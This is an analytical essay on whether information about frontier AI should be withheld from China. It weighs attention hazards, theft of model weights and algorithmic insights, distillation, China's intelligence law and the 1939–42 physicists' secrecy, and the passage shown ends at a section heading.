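# Should AI Information Be Withheld from China? Secrecy, Espionage and What Can Be Kept

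## The dispute and the kinds of information at stake

People who work on AI policy and safety in the United States and allied countries disagree about how much of what they know should reach China. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lead in building frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and Chinese companies follow close behind. The disagreement covers trade secrets as well as essays, test results and conversations at conferences.

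If a writer publishes an essay urging Washington to act because advanced AI will decide the balance of power between states, officials in Beijing can read it the same day. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, faced this choice in June 2024 and published. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could matter as much in war as the American-led coalition's technology did against Iraq in 1991. He expected China to compete in earnest "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", meaning when the Chinese Communist Party grasps the importance of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human experts across a wide range of fields. The essay itself might help the Party realize this. Yet Aschenbrenner also held that poor security makes it trivial for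 China to infiltrate American AI companies, and that China probably already steals Nvidia's chip designs from the supply chain in Taiwan. Both of these security claims are his own judgement, not the finding of a court or an investigation.

The essay thus contains both sides of the dispute. One side holds that Westerners should withhold important information about advanced AI from China, because telling a rival what to build, or even just that building it is urgent, helps the rival build it. The other side replies that China already obtains most of this information, so withholding it protects little. Both claims can be true of different kinds of information, so much depends on which kind is meant. Aschenbrenner treats Beijing as not yet attentive to AGI but quite able to take the means of building it.

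### What there is to withhold

Strategic information concerns why AI matters, how fast it is moving and what states might do, rather than how to build it. One example is the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which holds that whoever reaches AGI first will gain lasting dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the spread of this idea through US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, alongside the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Such ideas can be stated in a sentence. Many are public, in essays, podcasts and testimony, while some are in private forecasts and government memoranda. They may also be wrong. A January 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disputed the idea of a decisive advantage, arguing that Chinese labs could probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence. But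 a government can start a crash programme on a mistaken belief as easily as on a correct one. The risk that drawing attention to an idea, even a public one, will lead a rival to act on it is called an attention hazard, and it is greatest for strategic information.

Safety information consists of test results, incident reports and methods that bear on whether AI systems are dangerous and how to make them less so. Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, listed what she would like companies to share in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*: results of tests for capabilities and risks, the goals they train their models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions sufficient, data on how far AI already automates AI research, and reports from whistleblowers. Most of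 this material is in ordinary company documents, from a page to a few hundred pages long. Staff see it first, government testers and outside auditors sometimes see part of it, and the public sees what the company releases. Toner pointed out that the list overlaps little with trade secrets. She also thought that some items, such as tests of a model's ability to help with cyber operations or with biological and nuclear weapons, were better disclosed directly to the US government than published. The list overlaps more with strategic information, since data on automated AI research would also show Beijing how fast frontier AI is advancing.

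An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that improves how AI systems are built. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, describes insights that range from a few spoken sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. The same insight often exists in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, so a thief can copy it, photograph it or coax it out of someone at a party. Some insights stay within a small research team, but many have to be shared with engineers who need them for their work. Outsiders can infer a few from a product's behaviour. An insight's size does not indicate its value. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

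These insights accumulate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute (processing power) language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain each year in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A single insight can keep its value for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon someone else finds it or something better.

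Training data are the text and other material from which a model learns. Toner describes collections of several trillion words, much of it from the open internet, along with human-written examples of important tasks and rankings in which people or AI systems compare answers. At about six characters a word, a trillion words takes up about six terabytes. A rival can scrape the internet for itself, but it cannot easily reproduce a company's selection of material or the work it commissioned. The companies' data teams and outside suppliers see both. Mercor, one of those suppliers, lost four terabytes of data to hackers in spring 2026.

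Chip designs are large sets of engineering files for processors such as Google's TPUs, which train and run AI models. The designer's engineers hold the files, and manufacturing partners see what they need for production. A stolen design is of limited use without a leading-edge factory to make the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the vast majority of those factories.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a file. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. Toner puts the file size for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to smuggle out. A company can keep the weights on a limited number of secured servers and restrict access to them. Paying customers send questions over the internet and receive answers without ever seeing the weights. A thief who gets the file has the model without needing the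 expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars it took to train.

Stolen weights and stolen insights help a rival in different ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful. A rival that learned the method before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained from then on, provided it also had the compute, data and engineers. Unlike stolen weights, the method would not have given the rival a new model to run.

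### Distillation and open-weight release

A rival can also gain capabilities without breaking into a server, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. According to Toner, a competitor who distills another company's model can speed up or skip stages of development, but cannot copy the model wholesale. American companies say that Chinese firms have distilled their models on a large scale, in breach of their terms of service.

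In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chinese companies release many of their models this way, and according to the Lowy Institute commentary, American technology companies sometimes use them.

### Three acts and three recipients

"Withholding" can mean not publishing, not discussing a subject with Chinese counterparts, or protecting information from theft. People often argue about one of these as if the answer also settled the others.

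A decision not to publish an essay keeps it from Beijing, but also from the American public, allied governments and critics who might have found mistakes in it. Declining to talk with Chinese counterparts is a narrower restriction. Even if the facts are all public already, a conversation adds emphasis and credibility, and it lets the other side ask questions. It also brings back information, which the party that declines to talk gives up. Protection against theft covers what an organisation has already decided to keep to itself, and RAND grades such protection on a scale of five security levels. A company can guard its weights heavily while publishing its safety tests and sending staff to meetings in Beijing. It can also publish nothing and still fail to secure what it holds.

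The recipients also differ. China's intelligence services are the Ministry of State Security, which is the main civilian service, and military services under the Central Military Commission. They can steal information, but they would need engineers from outside the services to use a training method. AI companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax have those engineers and can use an algorithmic insight immediately. Researchers and ordinary readers in China mostly get public information, and some of the researchers work on AI safety.

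Not publishing works best against that last group and worst against the spies. Even if they are the readers an author most wants to exclude, they may still be able to steal an unpublished paper from a poorly defended server. Toner argues, in discussing disclosure rules, that sensitive information inside companies is already exposed to espionage, and that anyone weighing the danger of disclosing it should compare that danger with the existing risk.

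People of Chinese origin who live and work elsewhere are not a fourth recipient. Toner wants closer vetting of staff with access to sensitive secrets, but wants it aimed at individuals because foreign nationals contribute enormously to American AI. Some people of Chinese origin may still come under pressure from Beijing. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on China's intelligence law, notes that the Chinese leadership defines who is Chinese by ancestry as well as citizenship, which exposes people of Chinese descent to more surveillance and coercion. This exposure is not evidence that they work for the Chinese state.

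### Companies and the state in China

Discussion of how far information given to a Chinese company also reaches the state usually starts with China's *National Intelligence Law*, which the legislature adopted on 27 June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand such help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work face a warning, up to fifteen days' detention or prosecution.

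Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, read the law broadly. Earlier security laws mostly obliged citizens to help stop foreign spying, but he thought this one shifted towards making them help with China's own spying. He stressed that the law did not define "intelligence", distinguish obstruction from failure to help, or explicitly give anyone a right to refuse.

The same text supports a narrower reading. Article 8 requires intelligence work to be lawful and to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Under Article 11, the agencies should collect information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security and interests, which sounds more like counterintelligence than gathering other countries' technology. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to make citizens take an active part in collecting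 information. He added that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist anyway.

Scholars also differ on whom the law covers. A May 2017 draft named enterprises and social groups, but the final version refers only to "organisations". Tanner saw the change as a softening, while Carlsson saw it as a deliberate choice to include every kind of organisation. Carlsson reads the law as covering the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and the Chinese branches of foreign companies, but not the foreign parent companies. Beijing's stated position is narrower. Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted in 2019 that organisations must assist intelligence work, but told reporters that China asks its companies to obey local law when abroad, according to the Financial Times.

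The law's wording may matter less than this argument suggests. Carlsson concludes that the law confirmed an existing practice, and that companies and citizens comply because power lies with the party-state, whose courts offer them little protection. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by Canada's security service, likewise describes the law as codifying what China's security services already did. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), a study by an American research group, refers to the government's "legal and extra-legal" ability to compel companies with headquarters in China. A Chinese AI company therefore probably could not keep something from the security services if they asked for it, but we cannot learn from the law whether they have asked or what they received.

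It is harder to establish whether information also flows the other way, from the intelligence agencies to companies. Article 12 allows the agencies to cooperate with organisations and entrust work to them, but no article obliges them to pass on what they steal. In April 2026 Toner was still urging American intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation efforts and whether the government helps them.

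People take four positions in this dispute. Some would withhold a broad range of information, including strategic arguments. Others think silence is futile because China already has most of what matters. A third group would deliberately tell Chinese officials and scientists about the dangers of AI. A fourth, whose position is close to Toner's, would guard weights and algorithmic insights but disclose most safety information. Choosing among these positions depends on several factual questions: what already has Beijing's attention, what thieves have taken from AI companies, what reaches China without theft, how much acquired knowledge helps, and what secrecy can achieve and what harm it does.

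## The case for withholding information from China

People who want to keep information about advanced AI from China make two separate arguments. The first is that China's leaders may not have decided to pursue AGI at full effort, and Western talk of its importance could persuade them to. The second is that with American model weights and algorithmic insights, China could catch up cheaply, whatever its leaders had believed beforehand. Writers, researchers and officials would have to say less to avoid drawing Beijing's attention, while protecting technical secrets would require companies to change how they hire staff, store files and build data centres.

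### Drawing a rival's attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can do harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous even without data, because a capable developer who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Even when the data and the idea are already public, drawing attention to them can add to the danger, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

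Bostrom explained that this hazard arises because someone who means harm has countless options to search through, so anyone who points out the most potent ones saves him work. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, they suggest to an attacker that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. The more accurately they identify their own worst weaknesses, the more their discussion helps him. Governments face a similar search when they choose where to put money and talent, and a rival's excitement about one technology is an easy hint to pick up. Bostrom did not estimate how often such hazards cause harm or weigh them against the benefits of open discussion. He showed that repeating a public idea can be dangerous, but he did not show that essays about AGI are dangerous.

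The pseudonymous essayist Gwern described how this might work with China in a November 2024 thread, shortly after a US congressional commission recommended a crash programme to build AGI. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces most of the thread, which drew on a podcast by Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had recently visited China. In Gwern's reading, Chinese science rewards incremental work and discourages daring leaps, but does superb follow-up work once the state sets a clear target and pays for it. Gwern thought the state had set no such target for AGI because its leaders worried more about chips, Taiwan and demographics, and that nobody would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit backing from the very top. Chinese officials and investors, in this account, expected to let the Americans go first,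 copy the results a few years later and win the market, much as the carmaker BYD followed Tesla.

A country in this position can change course quickly. Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* imagines that the United States builds AGI and shows it off. Other governments then know that AGI is possible, learn more and more about how to build it, and can imitate or steal the first version. In this scenario, Xi Jinping realises his mistake and declares a national emergency, and China has its own AGI about a year later. Gwern compares this with the atomic bomb. Other countries, above all the Soviet Union, wanted their own as soon as the United States had one.

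In the thread, Gwern argued against racing and challenged supporters of a race to say what the United States would do with its year of supremacy. It could hack Chinese AI programmes, bomb them, license the technology to Beijing or simply enjoy the economic growth, but Gwern doubted that anyone had a plan they would carry out. Gwern was not calling for silence, but people who would withhold strategic information can use the same premises. If a capable follower is only waiting for a clear target, American officials and essayists who call AGI decisive may provide one before anyone has built AGI.

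Hsu disputed part of this picture. In the podcast he had spoken of national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and supply the power. After the thread circulated, he clarified that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier in AI, including AGI. He agreed with Gwern that China has fewer people who expect AI to bring either doom or a technological rapture, especially in top government posts, but he thought the leadership had already decided to keep up. By November 2025, the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* presented "fast follow" as a deliberate Chinese strategy, beginning with hard work to catch up in chip production. The more deliberate the strategy, the less Western talk can add to China's efforts, although such talk could still frighten a government that has decided to keep up into trying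 to win.

### An unwritten norm

Few people have advised in print against alerting China to the importance of AGI, because publishing that advice would itself alert China. The evidence that a norm against doing so exists therefore comes from passing remarks and from what people have refrained from doing.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he would probably not be talking about lab security if the labs could already resist ordinary economic espionage, adding, "I wouldn't want to wake up the CCP more."

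The evidence of restraint comes mainly from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long been interested in AI risk. By one person's recollection, in a comment on the forum post *Question about contacting EAs in China*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had been cautious about translating the movement's writings into Chinese, and this had delayed most such efforts for many years. A later post, *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, still recommended avoiding broad, low-fidelity outreach, but welcomed the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, two books that discuss the dangers of advanced AI.

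"Low-fidelity" suggests that these people worried about Chinese readers getting a garbled version of their ideas, which is different from worrying that the Chinese government would get an accurate one. Their caution kept some arguments about AI risk from Chinese readers, but it does not show that they feared an attention hazard. That caution has since weakened. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* now recommends work on AI safety in China, and on mutual understanding between Chinese and Western specialists, as one of the most promising China-related careers.

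### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding technical secrets

Aschenbrenner set out the argument about secrets at length in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The argument rests on several premises, and a reader can doubt one while accepting the others.

In 2024 he thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China. He feared China stealing a later model, one able to do AI research by itself, just before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. China could then run copies of the model as automated researchers and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind until then.

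Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic insights mattered more in the short run. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude each year, a factor of about 3.2, which is close to the trend RAND's researchers reported. At that rate, a country two years behind in algorithms would need ten times the compute to train an equally good model, and a country four years behind would need a hundred times. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls on chips raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold. On these figures, one year's algorithmic insights would cancel the effect of the controls.

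He also expected labs to run short of fresh internet text, so that adding compute would no longer produce better models. To get past this "data wall", they would need a new method, perhaps a form of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its own attempts. A country without this method would be unable to keep improving its models, however many chips it had.

This advantage exists only if the insights are not public. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that until a few years earlier almost everything had been published, including the transformer and the rules for balancing a model's size against its training data. He thought this was why Chinese labs and open-weight developers had good models. Because the leading labs had stopped publishing, he expected American companies to pull far ahead unless their insights leaked.

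He then argued that they were leaking. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with little vetting or separation between teams, and that staff kept material on ordinary online services and talked about work at parties. Google DeepMind, which he considered probably the best protected lab, had placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4. Apart from that self-assessment, much of the evidence comes from a former employee of a competing lab and describes conditions in 2024.

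The next premise is that the labs could protect their secrets better. Aschenbrenner believed that only dozens of people at each lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. He compared labs with quantitative trading firms, where an employee could give away most of the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, but many of these firms have kept their advantage for years or decades.

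He thought private companies could reach that standard, and that it would be enough against ordinary economic espionage but not against the Ministry of State Security once AGI became its first priority. An unnamed security specialist told him that, even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights. Reducing the chance below 10% would require something close to a government project, with data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and researchers who hold security clearances and work in secure rooms.

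Finally, he argued that the work had to start at once, because this kind of protection takes years to build. In June 2024 he predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check the prediction, because a lab still has its ideas after someone steals them.

Aschenbrenner thought the size of the American lead mattered. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, but with only one or two months it would have to take enormous risks to stay in front. Stolen models could also spread to Russia, Iran and North Korea. He saw secrecy as a route to an agreement with Beijing as well. Once both governments knew that the democracies would win, he told Patel, Washington could offer China a share of the benefits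 and a promise not to use superintelligence against it. He did not expect such a deal to hold between close rivals, because either could break it and gain a decisive lead within months. His argument for withholding technical secrets therefore leaves room for talks with China, though they would come after the United States had secured its lead.

Companies might object that such precautions would slow them down. Aschenbrenner answered that a country is better off slowing its research to 90 per cent of its former speed than losing all of it to a rival.

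### Calls for the state to step in

Others have since asked the US government to impose security on the labs. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposed stricter rules for more dangerous models. Low-risk models would remain unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish information and test for safety, while the state would enforce secrecy for the models' weights and new algorithms. For the most dangerous models, the government would audit the data centres, vet the staff and classify both the models and the methods of building them. Abilities such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning would determine which models belong in the top group.

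Arnold, a political scientist, took this position although he has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to make labs disclose their safety tests and precautions. Arnold supported disclosure but pointed out that it would not stop spies. He also thought commercial firms could not defend themselves against a determined state, so he backed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill that would have the National Security Agency draw up a security plan for highly sensitive AI systems.

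His evidence about China is less certain than his recommendations. He wrote that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting American labs. He also relied on an April 2025 report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI judged that China can probably already access important secrets, including model weights. These are informed judgements about what a capable service would do. His argument does not need them to be proven, because a lab that waits for proof of theft before improving its security will act too late. But the amount of information that better security would protect depends on how much has already been stolen, which we cannot know from these judgements.

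### Warning Washington without alerting Beijing

The two arguments for withholding can conflict, and Aschenbrenner's own conduct is the best example. He called it a "saving grace" that the Chinese Communist Party probably did not yet believe in AGI, because this meant it was not yet making its most extreme efforts to steal the technology. But he wrote this in a public online essay that could have encouraged such efforts, since it described AGI as the most powerful weapon ever built and American labs as easy to steal from.

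His remark to Patel explains the choice. If China can already take the secrets with little effort, a public warning does limited extra damage and may get the labs to protect themselves. The reasoning holds only if the labs react faster than the spies. If Chinese intelligence steps up its efforts while the labs carry on as before, the warning will have made theft more likely.

Visible security can also attract attention. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable and study it harder. A company that moves its researchers into secure rooms and its chips onto a guarded base shows every foreign intelligence service where to look. Aschenbrenner would presumably accept this, because he expected Beijing to recognize AI's importance anyway and wanted the security in place first. Someone who still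 hopes that Beijing will not recognize it has reason to prefer less visible measures.

If everyone stays silent, Congress is unlikely to pass a bill like the one Arnold supported, because nobody will have explained in public why it matters. Private briefings partly avoid this problem, but they work only if the people briefed believe what they hear and everyone else who knows the same things keeps quiet.

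### The physicists' secrecy of 1939 to 1942

Leo Szilard faced both of these difficulties when he tried to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. Aschenbrenner cites the episode as a success for secrecy, and it is the closest historical test of what withholding research can achieve.

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In such a reaction, a neutron splits or transforms an atom, releasing more neutrons that do the same to other atoms. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the kind of chain reaction he then had in mind would not work, and they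 found scientific secrecy alien.

News that uranium atoms can split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard went to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, and asked him to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction improbable and considered it prudent to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it more prudent to assume that it would happen.

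On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He explained the danger and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission research, but not secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

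The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay printing. When they then learned of the French publication, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, on which the possibility of a chain reaction depended.

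Szilard's allies now proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to prove who made each discovery first, but that the journals hold them back. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that had detected neutrons of a different kind.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, objected while visiting the United States. He very much doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to hide important results from military experts when the subject was already public. Aschenbrenner quotes Teller's recollection that Bohr also insisted secrecy must never enter physics. Bohr nevertheless agreed and drafted a letter asking his own institute to withhold its results.

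The plan failed in Paris. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. He and his colleagues strongly doubted that everyone would respect an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also expected that manuscripts passed around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. The finding that each fission releases two or three neutrons was published. Physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later.

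Several of the most important steps came after the plan failed in 1939, and Weart lists three from the spring of 1940 that stayed unpublished. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Louis Turner realised that reactors could produce plutonium. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls concluded that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The last two results led to the bombs dropped on Nagasaki and Hiroshima respectively.

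Aschenbrenner stresses the result about carbon. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him to withhold it, but gave way. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite, a form of carbon, and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Without Fermi's figures the Germans had nothing to check this against, and they turned to heavy water, which is scarce and hard to produce. Aschenbrenner, who follows Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, believes this choice doomed the German project. If so, secrecy worked with a great deal of luck. Nobody in New York could have known that Bothe would make a mistake, and a second, careful measurement in Germany would have corrected it.

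Weart's list also shows where secrecy could not have helped. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor would run if someone found a suitable moderator. None of them published this, but their silence made little difference because each group worked it out separately. The censorship could protect only particular results that rivals had missed or got wrong.

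Secrecy could not hide that the Americans were working on something. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, found no new papers on nuclear physics in recent American journals. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start one too. The New York Review of Books, which recounts the story from the historian David Holloway's work, says the letter's effect is unclear. Flyorov had already tried to win over colleagues and officials, without success. The Kremlin also had reports from Soviet spies, who had been following the British and American efforts since shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Flyorov returned from the front to nuclear research in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed his inference, according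 to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

The silence therefore hid the physicists' results but revealed that there was a project. Flyorov could infer this from the missing papers because nuclear physicists had published eagerly until they stopped, and they had no commercial reason to stop. AI companies do have a commercial reason, so when OpenAI or Google publishes less about its methods, a Chinese engineer can attribute it to competition and learn little about what the US government thinks. If safety researchers who had always published freely all stopped in the same year, the reason would be much easier to guess.

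### Two objections

Critics say the attention argument comes too late because China has already heard about AGI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) found that Chinese technology media have covered Aschenbrenner's essay and others like it. Bostrom answered this objection long before, arguing that an idea can be public without being prominent and that further discussion makes it more prominent. A million people may read about AGI while the few who control the national budget do nothing about it, and another speech in Washington might prompt those few to act.

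This reply is partly correct, but it becomes weaker over time. If prominence is a matter of degree, one more essay on a familiar theme adds very little to it, but withholding the essay gives up all the good it might have done at home. The argument for withholding is stronger for information that is still new, such as an unpublished forecast, and for statements from people whom Beijing has special reason to believe. It also depends on Gwern's claim that the Chinese leadership has not yet made up its mind, which Hsu disputed in 2024.

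Patel raised the main objection to the argument about secrets when he asked why China would not find the next breakthrough independently if it fits on the back of a napkin. Several inventors developed the light bulb at about the same time because earlier inventions had made it the obvious next step. Everyone in AI already suspected that the next step was some form of reinforcement learning. If the breakthrough instead depends on the intuition of exceptional researchers, a thief cannot copy it from a file.

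Aschenbrenner answered that the basic approach is quick to communicate, but making it work takes many details, and the engineering of large training runs depends on experience that China can acquire for itself. Patel asked why China could manage the engineering but not the reinforcement learning. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner said, and told the story of Fermi's graphite. A single mistake can delay a rival by years, but nobody can plan on a rival making one.

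His stronger argument was that delay is valuable even if China finds everything in the end. He expected a locked-down American effort to lead by two years, and said that six months or a year would also matter enormously, since during an intelligence explosion a year might separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superhuman one. But Bostrom had noted, in a general discussion of military research, that secrets may leak faster as the lead grows, so that a country can never stay more than about one generation ahead. In that case, inventing faster would bring both countries to more dangerous weapons sooner without lengthening the lead.

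Much of the disagreement between Patel and Aschenbrenner stems from different views of how fast AI will progress. If an intelligence explosion is coming, keeping a secret for a year could determine who controls the outcome and how carefully they proceed. If AI spreads through the economy gradually, as Patel suggested it might, a rival that finds the same method a year later can still catch up.

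## The case that China already has most of it

Others reply that China already has most of this information, so Western silence mainly deprives Western readers. This claim has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that Chinese intelligence services are trying to extract information from American AI companies. A stronger one is that the services have lasting access to the companies' internal research, through employees or hacked networks. The strongest is that they could take the weights of any frontier model whenever they chose. Few people doubt that the services are trying, but attempts alone would not make withholding futile.

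### Who claims what

American officials and AI companies say that spies are trying to steal AI secrets. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, FBI Director Kash Patel calls protecting these secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, said people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. Such applicants are not necessarily Chinese, since North Korea has also placed many remote workers in American companies this way.

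In July 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that China's hacking programme was larger than those of every other major country combined. A 2023 FBI assessment, cited in a Mint article on Chinese espionage, found that China-backed hackers outnumbered the bureau's entire cyber staff by at least 50 to 1. Both statements cover hacking against every kind of target. They show that China could assign many hackers to a few AI companies, but not that it has done so or that the hackers got in. The ratio also leaves out the National Security Agency and the companies' own security teams.

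Far fewer people say in public that Chinese services have lasting access. Some Trump administration officials have alleged that Chinese employees of AI and technology companies share secrets with Beijing. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in October 2026 that he was "90%" sure China has spies in both companies.

Coxon also believes that China can hack the companies at any time, so he too holds the boldest version. Aschenbrenner and the consultancy Gladstone AI had already come close to it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was similarly scathing about the labs' security, according to a Fortune (2024) article that recounts how Soviet spies infiltrated Los Alamos, where the United States built its first atomic bombs. All of these people were judging how weak the defences were, without pointing to a particular set of stolen weights.

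The US government's most prominent accusations in 2026 were about distillation. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take AI secrets, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a warning about China-based AI companies, which Townsend (2026) describes in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called distillation the technical word for stealing American models, and Beijing calls it common practice in the industry, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Whoever is right, a company can distill a model by questioning a commercial product, so evidence of distillation is not evidence of a spy in the laboratory.

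### Coxon's 90%

Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of moving irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence. A month later he told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at both companies. He gave his figure when Bet-David asked how sure he was.

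聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a Taiwanese report that draws on the South China Morning Post, notes that Coxon offered no evidence. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026), a longer account of the interview, gives only one ground for his claim, which is that people inside the companies talk about spies, sometimes as a joke. Coxon named nobody. When Bet-David mentioned Mark Chen, an Asian-American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not consider Chen a spy. He added that he did not want a witch hunt, and he admitted that he was no specialist in security procedures.

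Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible. It is hard to test and easy to misuse. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers working in the United States come from China, slightly more than the 37% who come from the United States. Accusing unnamed spies can cast suspicion on all the researchers from China, although the figure doesn't show whom any of them work for. Antena 3 made matters worse by reporting that almost 40% of employees at American AI labs are Chinese, which MacroPolo did not find.

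Coxon's experience is some evidence, since a researcher can see how easily a colleague could copy a document or pass on an idea over dinner. But researchers do not normally see the results of counterintelligence investigations, and the talk he heard is weak evidence because the companies' own warnings would lead employees to joke about spies whether or not there were any. Mint reports that OpenAI's security training warns staff about a spy who brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee, and about agents who offer sex or romance. The company also tells staff to wipe their whiteboards in case the cleaners are compromised. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

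Coxon also said the companies do not run background checks on their staff. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insiders. Outsiders cannot easily check either statement.

His 90% estimate is therefore a guess based on relevant but limited experience. It may still be right, and there are better arguments for it than the one he gave.

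### Why a theft might stay hidden

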